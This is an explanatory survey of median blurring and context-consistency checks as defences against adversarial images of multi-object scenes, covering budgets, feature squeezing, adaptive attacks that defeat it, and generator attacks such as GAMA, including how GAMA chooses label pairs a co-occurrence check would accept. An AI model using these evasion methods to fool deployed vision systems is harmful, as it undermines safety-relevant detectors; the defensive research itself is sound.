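# Median blurring and context-consistency checks as defences against adversarial images with several objects

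## Adversarial images, scenes with several objects, and where the two defences act

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes a vision model answer wrongly although a person still recognises what the image shows. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found in 2013 that gradient optimisation, which is also used to train neural networks, reliably produces such changes. Much of the research that followed used photographs with a single dominant object, whereas a street or a kitchen contains several. Having several objects gives the attacker more labels to falsify, but it also gives the defender some evidence to use, because the objects in a real scene tend to belong together.

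Two lightweight defences apply to images of this kind. A median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it before the model receives the image. A context-consistency check tests whether the objects in the model's answer fit together and fit the scene. Neither requires retraining the victim model, the classifier or object detector that the attacker wants to mislead. The mitigations that NIST considers most promising require considerably more resources: adversarial training (training the model on attacked images with their correct labels), certified techniques that evaluate predictions under added noise, and formal verification. NIST's list does not include median blurring or context checks, and most direct measurements of these two defences date from 2017 to 2022.

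### The perturbation budget

An image reaches a model as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 values, three for each pixel, and each value lies between 0 and 255. Write $x$ for the clean image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget, epsilon, caps the largest change to any single value:

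$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

This is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation. With a budget of 10, a value of 120 may become anything from 110 to 130, a shift of at most 4 per cent of the full range. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022), an attack on multi-object scenes, and *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), an attack on object detectors, both use a budget of 10. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, this budget is 10/255, or about 0.039. The cap does not limit how many values change, so an attacker may shift all 150,528 at once.

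Real attackers need not respect any such cap. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this way of bounding the attacker highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails against bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too. NIST cites a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation.

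### Models, scores and datasets

A photograph of a road crossing might show a stop sign, a car and a pedestrian. A single-label classifier returns one label for the whole image, so it can identify only one of the three. Such classifiers are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the highest-ranked label is correct.

A multi-label classifier marks each category it covers as present (1) or absent (0), so one that covers 80 categories should return three ones and 77 zeros for this photograph. Aich and colleagues score such models by the Hamming score. For each image, this is the number of labels that appear in both the true set and the predicted set, divided by the number that appear in either, and the results are averaged over all images. If an attack replaces "stop sign" with "speed-limit sign" and leaves the car and the person alone, the sets share two of four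 labels and the score is 50 per cent. The similarly named Hamming loss instead counts wrong entries in the whole list. Two of the 80 are wrong here, so the same answer would look 97.5 per cent correct.

An object detector also locates the objects in an image. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence value, and is usually scored by mean average precision. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and sufficiently overlaps the box around a real object of that category. The common threshold is 0.5, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. For each category, the evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident and plots precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under that curve is the category's average precision, and the mean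 over categories is the final score, which lies between 0 and 1.

These scales have different baselines. On unattacked images, the victim models in the *GAMA* experiments averaged 73.8 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of mostly single-object photographs. The multi-label classifiers averaged Hamming scores of 82.7 and 66.6 per cent on the two datasets described below, and four detectors averaged a mean average precision of 0.594. A ten-point loss is therefore not equivalent across the scales. The same applies to the accuracy that a defence loses on unattacked images, which is reported in percentage points of whichever score the experimenters chose.

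Two public datasets supply nearly all the multi-object images in this literature. Pascal VOC has 20 categories, and its images show on average 1.4 categories and 2.3 individual objects. MS COCO has 80 categories, and its images show on average 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects. If every VOC image shows at least one category, an average of 1.4 means that at most 40 per cent of the images can show two or more. COCO is therefore the fairer test of context checks, since a check that compares different labels has nothing to compare in a single-category image unless an attack adds a label.

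### What the attacker is after

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. *GAMA* is untargeted against a multi-label classifier.

Detectors can fail in more ways. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced a context check for detectors in *Connecting the Dots* and distinguished three attack goals. A miscategorisation attack changes an object's label, for example from stop sign to speed-limit sign. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, either by lowering the detector's confidence too far or by making it classify the region as background. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object of the attacker's choosing where there is none, such as on a patch of empty road.

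A context check needs different information depending on the attack's goal. If the attack changes an object's label or invents an object, the new label may clash with the rest of the scene. Hiding the stop sign leaves a car and a person, which often appear together. A check that looks only at the reported labels would find nothing inconsistent. To detect the attack, it would need some expectation of which objects should be present.

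### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the victim model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit images and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

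Individual papers use these terms more loosely. Aich and colleagues call an attack black-box if the victim differs from the surrogate model (the model the attacker holds and uses in the victim's place when preparing the attack) or if the data differ. The attacker does not query the victim. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a separate term, "no-box", for an attacker without knowledge or direct access, and this term would cover much of what the literature on generators calls black-box.

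Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) give a finer scale in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, a companion to *GAMA* by much the same group. They order four attack settings from least to most realistic. In all four, the attacker's surrogate is a multi-label classifier trained on Pascal VOC. In the white-box setting, the victim is the surrogate itself. In the black-box setting, the victim has a different architecture but the same data and task. In the "strict black-box" setting, the dataset also changes, to MS COCO. In the "extreme black-box" setting, the task changes too, to single-label classification on ImageNet. The three black-box settings depend on transfer, which is the success of a perturbation against a model other than the one the attacker prepared it on.

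An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence. An attacker may have every parameter of a detector without knowing that a context check runs behind it, or may know that the operator blurs all incoming images without knowing anything about the model. A defence-unaware attack does not account for the defence, while a defence-aware, or adaptive, attack uses knowledge of it during optimisation. The table sorts four experiments by both kinds of knowledge.

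| | Defence-unaware | Defence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds the victim model | Li and colleagues: ordinary gradient attacks on a detector that a context check guards | Yin and colleagues, white-box: the attack optimises against detector and check together |
| Attacker works from a surrogate | Aich and colleagues: generator perturbations against classifiers that sit behind a 3 × 3 median blur | Yin and colleagues, grey-box: the attacker trains his own detector and check on similar data |

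The attacker did not plan for a median blur in any of the four. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker unaware of the defence an absolute bare minimum. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security that the attacker is assumed to know how the defence works. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Little about median blurring or context-consistency checks meets those conditions. A blur has few window sizes to choose from, and anyone can compute the label statistics of a public dataset. Aich and colleagues took their co-occurrence matrix, the table of which labels appear together in the training images, from earlier published work.

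For the same reason, a success rate needs to be reported with the setting in which it was measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, warns that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly. An 80 per cent success rate when the attacker has full knowledge of the victim model is a different finding from the same rate against an unseen model.

### One image at a time, or a trained generator

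There are two broad ways to produce a perturbation. In the older one, the attacker optimises it for a single image. The attacker computes how the model's error responds to each pixel value, shifts the values slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats these steps. Each new image requires the whole procedure again.

The alternative is a perturbation generator, a neural network that the attacker trains once, on many images and against a surrogate model. The trained generator outputs a perturbation for any new image in a single pass, which saves a great deal of computation for an attacker with a hundred thousand images to falsify. Aich and colleagues add that image-specific perturbations transfer poorly to unknown models, and that generators do better because they learn from a whole distribution of images. The difference is one of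 degree, since attackers also transfer perturbations for single images from a surrogate to the real target, a method NIST lists as standard.

A blur that undoes one attack method's perturbations may do much less against another's, even at the same budget, because the budget limits the size of the changes but not their pattern. A test result for one method may therefore not hold for another.

### One photograph through both defences

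Li and colleagues illustrate their defence with a stop sign at a road crossing. They reason that a zebra crossing rarely appears together with a speed-limit sign. Suppose an attacker has added a perturbation, within a budget of 10, that makes the detector label the stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

A median blur filters the perturbed photograph before it reaches the detector. The filter removes values that stand out from their neighbours, and the detector uses only the filtered image. If the blur removes enough of the perturbation, the detector correctly outputs "stop sign". Otherwise, it still outputs "speed-limit sign", and the operator gets no warning that the picture was tampered with. The filter is applied to every photograph, so clean images lose fine detail too.

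The context check leaves the photograph unchanged and works on the detector's output. The simplest version uses the list of labels. Learned versions, such as that of Li and colleagues, also use features from inside the detector that describe each region and its surroundings. *GAMA* accordingly classes the blur as input processing and the check as output processing. At the crossing, the check should flag the image because a speed-limit sign does not suit the scene, but it does not correct the label to "stop sign".

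Only the median blur removes anything from the image. The context check can only flag a possible attack, so the system's operator has to decide beforehand how to respond, such as by discarding the frame or passing it to a person. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that withstands them.

A check that raises an alarm also needs its own measures, and Yin and colleagues use two. The fooling rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the victim model give the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The bypass rate is the share of those successful attacks that the check fails to flag. If 90 of 100 attacks fool the detector and 45 of those go unflagged, the fooling rate is 90 per cent and the bypass rate is 50 per cent. The bypass rate depends heavily on how readily the check raises an alarm. Yin and colleagues chose a threshold at which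 it wrongly flags one clean image in ten, which would cause many false alarms on a camera that takes pictures all day.

An operator can run both defences in sequence, since blurring acts on the model's input and the context check acts on its output. The check then uses labels that the detector produced from a blurred image. If the blur makes the detector mislabel a small object in a clean photograph, the wrong label may look out of place, and the check will flag an image that nobody attacked.

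## Applying a median blur and knowing what it can remove

To compute each output value, a median blur, or median filter, sorts the values in the pixel's window and takes the middle one. For a square window of odd width $n = 2r + 1$, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$y_{i,j} = \operatorname{median}\{x_{i+k,\,j+l} : -r \le k, l \le r\}$$

A 3 × 3 window ($r = 1$) holds nine values, so the output is the fifth smallest. The filter reads every window from the original image and writes its results to a new one, so the processing order does not affect the result. It is traditionally used on salt-and-pepper noise (isolated black and white specks), which it removes while keeping the edges of objects sharp.

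### Colour, borders and even windows

Median filters from different software libraries can give different results on colour images. OpenCV, a common computer-vision library, filters the red, green and blue channels independently, according to its reference page *Image Filtering*. The equivalent function in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, applies a single size setting to every dimension of the array, including colour. A size of 3 therefore takes the median of 27 values from all three channels together, which washes out the colours. To avoid this, the user has to set the size to (3, 3, 1) or restrict the filter to the two spatial axes.

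Taking the median of each colour channel separately can produce a colour that was not in the window. If three of nine pixels are pure red, three pure green and three pure blue, each channel has six zeros, so its median is zero and the output is black. A vector median filter avoids this by choosing the pixel whose colour has the smallest total distance to the others. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes such filters as highly effective against impulse noise but unable to adapt to structured adversarial perturbations.

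Where the window extends past the image border, SciPy by default mirrors the image at its edge, while OpenCV repeats the outermost pixel. The two rules give the same result for a 3 × 3 window, because the first mirrored row is a copy of the edge row, but they differ for windows of 5 × 5 and larger.

A 2 × 2 window has no central pixel and no single middle value. SciPy outputs the larger of the two middle values, so a window of 100, 102, 104 and 110 gives 104 instead of the textbook median of 103. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested SciPy's version as a defence, with the filtered pixel in the window's lower right corner. OpenCV accepts only odd window sizes above 1, so reproducing their 2 × 2 results requires another library.

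### What happens to a flat patch

This example uses a grey patch in which every value is 100, a perturbation budget of 10 and a 3 × 3 window. The examples here are illustrative arithmetic, not published experimental results.

Suppose the attacker raises a single pixel to 110. Every window that contains it also contains eight values of 100, so the fifth smallest value is 100 and the change disappears. An averaging filter would set nine pixels to 101.1. The median removes up to four altered pixels in a window completely.

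Now suppose the attacker changes every pixel, some to 90 and the rest to 110. The median of any nine such values is also 90 or 110. The filter picks the majority sign among the changes but does not reduce their size. *A 51.3 TOPS/W, 134.4 GOPS In-memory Binary Image Filtering in 65nm CMOS* (2021) describes a filtering chip that relies on the same property. On an image made of ones and zeros, the chip only has to count the ones in each 3 × 3 window and output a one if there are at least five.

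What survives the vote depends on the pattern:

- **Checkerboard.** A pixel at 110 shares its value with its four diagonal neighbours, which makes five against four. The pattern passes through unchanged.
- **Stripes one pixel wide.** A window centred on a row of 110s holds three of them and six 90s, so the filter swaps the two values everywhere.
- **Wide block.** If a 10 × 10 block of 110s lies in a field of 90s, every pixel inside it is surrounded by its own kind. Pixels along a straight side win by six to three. Only the four corner pixels, with four allies out of nine, change.

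*Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019), a survey of median filtering, describes the checkerboard and the stripes as worst cases and adds that a square window of any odd width leaves the checkerboard unchanged.

Random signs fall in between. If each pixel is equally likely to be 90 or 110, it changes sign when at least five of its eight neighbours have the opposite sign, which has a probability of 93/256, or about 36 per cent. An attacker chooses the signs so that every pixel pushes the model's answer in the same direction. After filtering, 64 per cent of the pixels still push that way and 36 per cent push against it. In a model that added up equal pushes, about 27 per cent of the effect would remain. The blur can therefore restore the correct answer even though each value is still as far from 100 as before.

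A median blur removes much less of a coarse pattern than of a fine one, because most pixels in a coarse pattern have neighbours with the same sign. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on hidden triggers planted in training data, reports a similar effect for averaging filters, where a 5 × 5 window suppressed a pixel-by-pixel pattern but was much less effective against a coarser one.

Textured patches behave less simply. One limit always holds: if no value in the window moves by more than epsilon, the median cannot move by more than epsilon either. Within that limit, the result depends on how much the clean values already differ. Consider a gentle slope, with the clean values on the left and the same patch under a checkerboard perturbation on the right:

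$$\begin{bmatrix} 92 & 94 & 96 \\ 98 & 100 & 102 \\ 104 & 106 & 108 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 102 & 84 & 106 \\ 88 & 110 & 92 \\ 114 & 96 & 118 \end{bmatrix}$$

The median is 100 on the left and 102 on the right, so the filter has reduced a change of 10 at the centre to a change of 2. In a flat region, it would have left the same checkerboard untouched. Strong texture also prevents any reduction. If the nine clean values are spaced 25 apart, changes of 10 cannot alter their order, so the output carries the full change of whichever pixel has the median value.

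### Choosing between 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5

A median blur with a larger window can remove larger clusters of altered pixels, up to four of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window and up to 12 of the 25 in a 5 × 5 window. It also removes real detail of the same size. A straight line one pixel wide fills only three places in a 3 × 3 window and disappears, while a line two pixels wide fills six and stays. A 5 × 5 window removes both lines. The 3 × 3 filter also removes isolated squares of 2 × 2 pixels, and the 5 × 5 filter removes isolated squares of 3 × 3 pixels.

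The 2 × 2 filter is gentler but biased towards bright pixels, because SciPy settles ties by taking the brighter value. A white lane marking one pixel wide doubles in width, whereas a dark cable of the same width against a bright sky disappears. The checkerboard of 90s and 110s, which no odd window can change, becomes a uniform 110, so the pattern is removed but the patch is ten levels too bright.

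These widths refer to the image that the filter receives. A traffic light nine pixels wide in a 640-pixel frame is about three pixels wide after the frame is shrunk to 224 pixels for a classifier. A filter applied after resizing therefore damages the traffic light more than one applied before.

Xu and colleagues measured how much median filtering lowers accuracy on clean images from three datasets. On ImageNet, the 2 × 2 filter lowered top-1 accuracy from 69.7 to 65.4 per cent, and the 3 × 3 filter lowered it to 62.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures 32 pixels wide, the 2 × 2 filter lowered accuracy from 94.8 to 89.3 per cent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both filters lowered it by less than half a percentage point. All three datasets are for single-label classification. Scenes with several objects tend to contain small and distant ones, so median filtering may lower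 accuracy more on them.

### The blur as a repair

Xu and colleagues coined the term feature squeezing for simple transformations that remove detail an attacker could exploit. Besides the median blur, they tested reducing the number of colour shades and applying non-local means, a filter that averages similar patches from a wider area. They ran eleven attacks, assuming an attacker with full access to the model but no knowledge of the squeezing. For each attack they started from 100 images that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy on repaired images can exceed the model's ordinary accuracy on clean ones.

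The attacks differ in which measure of change they keep small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every value up or down by the full budget in one step, which on a flat patch gives exactly the 90s and 110s in the example above. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind. DeepFool searches for the smallest change in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of all changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's (CW) attacks come in three versions, which minimise the largest change ($\ell_\infty$), the $\ell_2$ norm or the number of altered pixels ($\ell_0$). The table gives the results on ImageNet. The CW attacks have two figures because the experimenters tried two target labels.

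| Attack | Pixels changed (%) | Accuracy, no filter (%) | Accuracy, 2 × 2 (%) | Accuracy, 3 × 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99 | 1 | 22 | 33 |
| BIM | 98 | 0 | 28 | 41 |
| DeepFool | 98 | 11 | 72 | 66 |
| CW, $\ell_\infty$ | 85 and 95 | 0 and 0 | 75 and 81 | 73 and 76 |
| CW, $\ell_2$ | 32 and 54 | 10 and 3 | 81 and 84 | 77 and 79 |
| CW, $\ell_0$ | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 85 and 85 | 81 and 79 |

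The blur worked best against the $\ell_0$ attack, which changes the fewest pixels. When an attacker alters one pixel in 200, few windows contain enough altered pixels to set the median, however large each change is. The other squeezers lack this advantage. On CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 blur restored 88 and 85 per cent of the images under this attack, whereas reducing each colour channel to 16 shades restored only 7 and 10 per cent.

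The number of altered pixels cannot fully explain why some attacks resist the blur, since the CW $\ell_\infty$ attack changes nearly as many as BIM and the blur undid most of it. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM resist the blur because they make larger changes, but their own measurements do not support this for BIM. On both colour datasets, BIM's perturbations were smaller than those of the CW $\ell_\infty$ attack aimed at the least likely label, in both the largest single change and the $\ell_2$ norm, yet the blur repaired far fewer of the BIM images.

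A better explanation may be how far each attack goes after the model first makes an error. The CW attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so removing part of it is often enough to restore the correct answer. BIM keeps changing the image within its perturbation budget, and on ImageNet it left the model 99.7 per cent confident in the wrong label on average. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) makes much the same point, that the small changes that make these attacks impressive also make them easy to undo.

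In that shorter study they attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used only the 2 × 2 blur. It cut the success of targeted attacks from almost 100 per cent to between 1.1 and 5.7 per cent. But preventing the attacker's chosen label is easier than recovering the correct one. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, accuracy after blurring was 82 to 94 per cent on MNIST and 66 to 71 per cent on CIFAR-10. On clean images, blurring lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10, where this weaker classifier started at 78.3 per cent.

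The MNIST results for the $\ell_0$ attack seem to contradict the rule about few pixels. This attack was the hardest of the three CW attacks to repair, and in the larger study the 3 × 3 window did clearly better against it than the 2 × 2 window (67 and 59 per cent against 39 and 36). The tie rule may be responsible, because two adjacent bright pixels on a black background are enough to make the median of a 2 × 2 window bright, whereas a 3 × 3 window needs five.

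### The blur as a detector

Xu and colleagues intended feature squeezing mainly for detection. The operator runs the model twice, on the original image and on the blurred one, and compares the two lists of class probabilities. If $g$ is the model's output, the score is

$$s(x) = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{blurred}}) \rVert_1$$

The score is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities before and after the blur. It ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the model gives "speed-limit sign" 0.9 and "stop sign" 0.1 before the blur, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The operator sets the threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5 per cent of them exceed it. The threshold for the 2 × 2 blur on ImageNet was about 1.15, so this image would raise an alarm.

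With that threshold, the detector caught 81.6 per cent of the successful attacks. Like the repair, it was weak against FGSM and BIM, flagging only 36 and 42 per cent of them, but it flagged at least 98 per cent of the $\ell_0$ attacks. The 3 × 3 window did worse, catching 74.9 per cent overall and 48.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the smaller window caught 83.6 per cent. A stronger blur changes the model's answer on more clean images, so the threshold has to rise. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.94, close to the maximum of 2, so a window only slightly too large for the images made the detector miss more than half the attacks.

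Adding the other two squeezers and taking the highest of the three scores raised detection to 85.9 per cent on ImageNet and 84.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the median blur alone accounted for most of the detection on colour images. On MNIST, the blur combined with a reduction to pure black and white caught 98.2 per cent. The false alarm rate on ImageNet was 8.3 per cent, above the intended 5. In the study of CW attacks alone, a threshold chosen for overall accuracy caught 95 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 20 per cent of clean images. Xu and colleagues blamed the weaker classifier's unstable predictions, which suggests that such a detector needs a model that is already reliable on clean images.

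### Attackers who plan for the filter

None of these attackers knew about the blur. Xu and colleagues advised against using a single squeezer on its own, since an attacker might exploit the squeezing. They also wrote that they could not guarantee any particular configuration would withstand an adaptive attacker. An operator who blurs each image and trusts the result, as in the tests by Aich and colleagues, is using the filter in the way Xu and colleagues advised against.

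He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, supplied the missing test. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence, and treated the median filter as the first layer of the model under attack. The attack then minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot J(F(x'), y)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $F$ the classifier with the filter in front of it, and $J$ a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards an error. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a reliable error. Because the optimisation takes the filter into account at every step, it settles on changes that survive filtering.

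He and colleagues drew 100 test images from each dataset, discarded any that the model misclassified, and attacked the rest. On MNIST they tried nine window shapes from 1 × 2 to 5 × 5, and every attack succeeded against all nine. A defence could still force the attacker to make larger changes, so they compared the average $\ell_2$ distortion, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and filter | Attack success (%) | Average $\ell_2$ distortion |
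|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 100 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 100 | 1.57 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 | 100 | 1.29 |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 100 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, none | not stated | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 100 | 0.205 |

A distortion of 1.38 is roughly equal to switching two pixels from black to white. On MNIST, the 2 × 2 filter raised the distortion an attacker needed by 14 per cent, and the 5 × 5 filter cut it by more than half. He and colleagues noted that some filters make adversarial examples easier to find. The 5 × 5 filter probably does so because it erases strokes up to two pixels wide, which damages the digit before the attack begins. On CIFAR-10 the filter made practically no difference. A distortion of 0.205, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of such an image, changes each value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

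Comparing predictions did not stop the attackers either. Against a detector that combined the 2 × 2 blur with colour reduction, they searched for images that the model misclassified in the same way before and after squeezing, and they again succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images scored as less suspicious on average than the clean originals (0.168 compared with 0.225).

Xu and colleagues replied in the later version of their paper. They ran the attack on their own MNIST detector, which used a threshold of 0.0029 instead of He and colleagues' 0.3076. The success rate fell to 68 per cent for untargeted attacks and to 44 and 24 per cent for the two targeted ones. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced images that people would find suspicious or unrecognisable. When they clipped the finished perturbations to 0.3 of the full range,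 the success rate dropped to 1 per cent or less.

The reply is weaker than these numbers make it look. An attacker who has to stay within 0.3 would search within that limit from the start, so clipping a perturbation designed without the limit gives only weak evidence of what that attacker would find. The reply also covers only MNIST. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues evaded the combined detector with an average distortion of 0.60, or about three steps per colour value if spread evenly, and the objection that the images are unrecognisable hardly applies to changes that small.

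Xu and colleagues also proposed making the squeezing unpredictable, for example by choosing the region for the median at random. They tested this only on the black-and-white filter, by varying its cutoff. Doing so cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on MNIST from 68 to 17 per cent. The rate rose again to 46.5 per cent when the attacker optimised against three cutoffs at once, though this took still larger changes to the images.

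An attacker may not need to know about the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, made standard attacks stronger without tailoring them to the defence. At high strength, nearly all of them got past the combined detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in most cases with little visible distortion. This fits the explanation above for why the blur is so good at undoing minimal attacks. The high detection rates reported in 2017 partly reflect attacks that stopped as soon as they succeeded.

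He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. For feature squeezing, the results were mixed at best. Evading the combined detector took 23 per cent more distortion than evading colour reduction alone on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10. They also tested a group of classifiers that each specialise in certain confusions, and three detectors that other researchers had developed independently. The attacks defeated both. Together, the three detectors raised the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still imperceptible.

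Part of the reason is that examples built to evade one of the three detectors often evaded another as well, in 18 to 96 per cent of cases depending on the pair. Pairing a median blur with a context-consistency check would avoid this problem only if the two fail on different images. He and colleagues did not test such a pair, and all the defences they combined were applied to images with a single label.

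## How perturbation generators work and what patterns they leave

The attacks in the previous section work on one image at a time. A perturbation generator learns how to change images during training, before the attacker chooses which images to falsify. Whether a blur removes those changes depends on the pattern the generator learned to produce. The six methods described here date from 2017 to 2022. They share one training scheme and differ mainly in what the training rewards.

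### The common scheme

An image enters the generator, typically a convolutional network that shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it to its original size. The output is a complete new image, and at this stage nothing limits how far it departs from the original. A clipping step then enforces the perturbation budget:

$$x' = \min\big(x + \epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x - \epsilon)\big)$$

Here $G(x)$ is the generator's output and $x'$ is the image the attacker uses. With a budget of 10 and a clean value of 100, an output of 160 becomes 110, while an output of 104 is unchanged.

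During training, the attacker feeds both the clean and the clipped image to the surrogate model and measures how much its responses differ. The attacker then updates the generator's weights to increase this difference, keeping the surrogate's weights frozen, and repeats the process over the whole training set. This takes little compute. Aich and colleagues trained GAMA on a single consumer graphics card in about one hour for Pascal VOC and ten hours for MS COCO.

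Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues introduced GAP, the oldest of the six methods, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). GAP also has a universal form, in which the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image and misleads the model on most of them. According to *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the generator for this form receives a fixed random pattern instead of a photograph.

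### What each method rewards

GAP trains its generator to make the surrogate's final prediction wrong. The generator learns to maximize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label.

CDA (Cross-Domain Attack) also uses the final output but compares it with the output for the clean image. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, call this a relativistic loss. Suppose the surrogate gives a clean photograph a score of 8 for "stop sign" and 2 for "speed-limit sign", and gives the perturbed version 5 and 4. The ordinary loss uses only the 5 and the 4, which correspond to a 73 per cent probability of "stop sign" and a loss of 0.31. The relativistic loss first subtracts the clean scores, leaving −3 and +2, which reduces the share for "stop sign" to below 1 per cent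 and raises the loss to 5.0. The training signal on the correct label's score, which is one minus the "stop sign" share, grows from 0.27 to 0.99.

Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against a ResNet-152 classifier and tested them on ImageNet photographs. Against VGG-16, the stronger signal from the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate (here the share of images whose predicted label changes) to 87.0 per cent, from 79.2 per cent with the ordinary loss.

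TAP and BIA train the generator to change the surrogate's internal features, without using its final output. A classifier processes an image in layers, and each layer produces features, which are lists of numbers that represent the image at that point. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that an objective tied to the last layer may overfit to the surrogate's own categories, whereas middle layers presumably hold more general features that other networks share. Their method, BIA, lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed images' features, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction. TAP, from 2021, increases the squared difference between the features.

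The evidence for this argument varies with the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet and attacked classifiers for four sets of small images. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images averaged 85.4 per cent. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA lowered accuracy to 59.9 per cent and CDA lowered it to 66.0. With ResNet-152, BIA lowered it to 64.6 per cent and CDA to 65.9. CDA did slightly better with DenseNet-169, at 65.1 per cent against 66.7 for BIA. An optional module that randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training images improved BIA's results with all three surrogates.

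LPD-Attack, the method in the companion paper by Aich and colleagues, takes advantage of scenes with several objects by comparing features location by location at several middle layers. In a street photograph with a person and a bicycle, for example, the objective pushes the perturbed features at the person's head away from the clean features at the same spot and towards clean features from elsewhere in the picture, such as the bicycle's tyre. It also increases the overall difference between the perturbed and clean features. The attacker doesn't need outlines of the objects, because different places in such an image usually show different things.

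The attack's stated aim is to make the victim model report objects that are not in the scene. But its objective uses features from the scene itself, so the model might instead report objects that are there. If the model misses the person in a scene and reports only the bicycle, a context check has no conflicting labels to find. This is an inference from the objective, which does not control which wrong labels appear.

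GAMA adds a second model to the surrogate. CLIP, which learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions, turns a picture or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to pictures and sentences that match. GAMA's objective has three parts:

- It separates the surrogate's features for the perturbed image from those for the clean image, as BIA does.
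- It moves the perturbed features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image.
- It moves them towards CLIP's embedding of a sentence that describes the clean image badly.

Aich and colleagues removed the parts in turn and found that both CLIP terms strengthened the attack. It is less certain that this happens because the generator exploits the meaning of the sentences, as they suggest. GAMA compares CLIP's embeddings directly with features from a surrogate layer chosen because it also produces 512 numbers. The two sets of numbers need not represent the same things, and no step trains the surrogate to match CLIP. Pulling the features towards the embedding of a sentence about a car and a bicycle therefore does not guarantee that a victim model will predict a car and a bicycle.

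### How GAMA picks plausible pairs of labels

The sentences follow a template, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog", with two labels from the training dataset. Pascal VOC's 20 categories allow 400 ordered pairs, many of which never occur in a real photograph. GAMA filters them with a co-occurrence matrix:

$$O_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if labels } i \text{ and } j \text{ appear together in at least one training image} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

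Only label pairs with an entry of 1 in the matrix become sentences. During training, GAMA draws a random batch of these sentences and selects the one whose embedding is least similar to the clean image's. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, one selected sentence was "car and bicycle". The attacker needs the dataset's list of labels and the matrix, but not the labels of individual images.

The simplest context check uses the same table and raises an alarm when the victim model outputs two labels whose entry is 0. Every pair that GAMA can choose has an entry of 1, so the check would accept it. If an attack turns "sofa, bottle" into exactly "car, bicycle", a check limited to this table raises no alarm, even though the photograph shows a living room.

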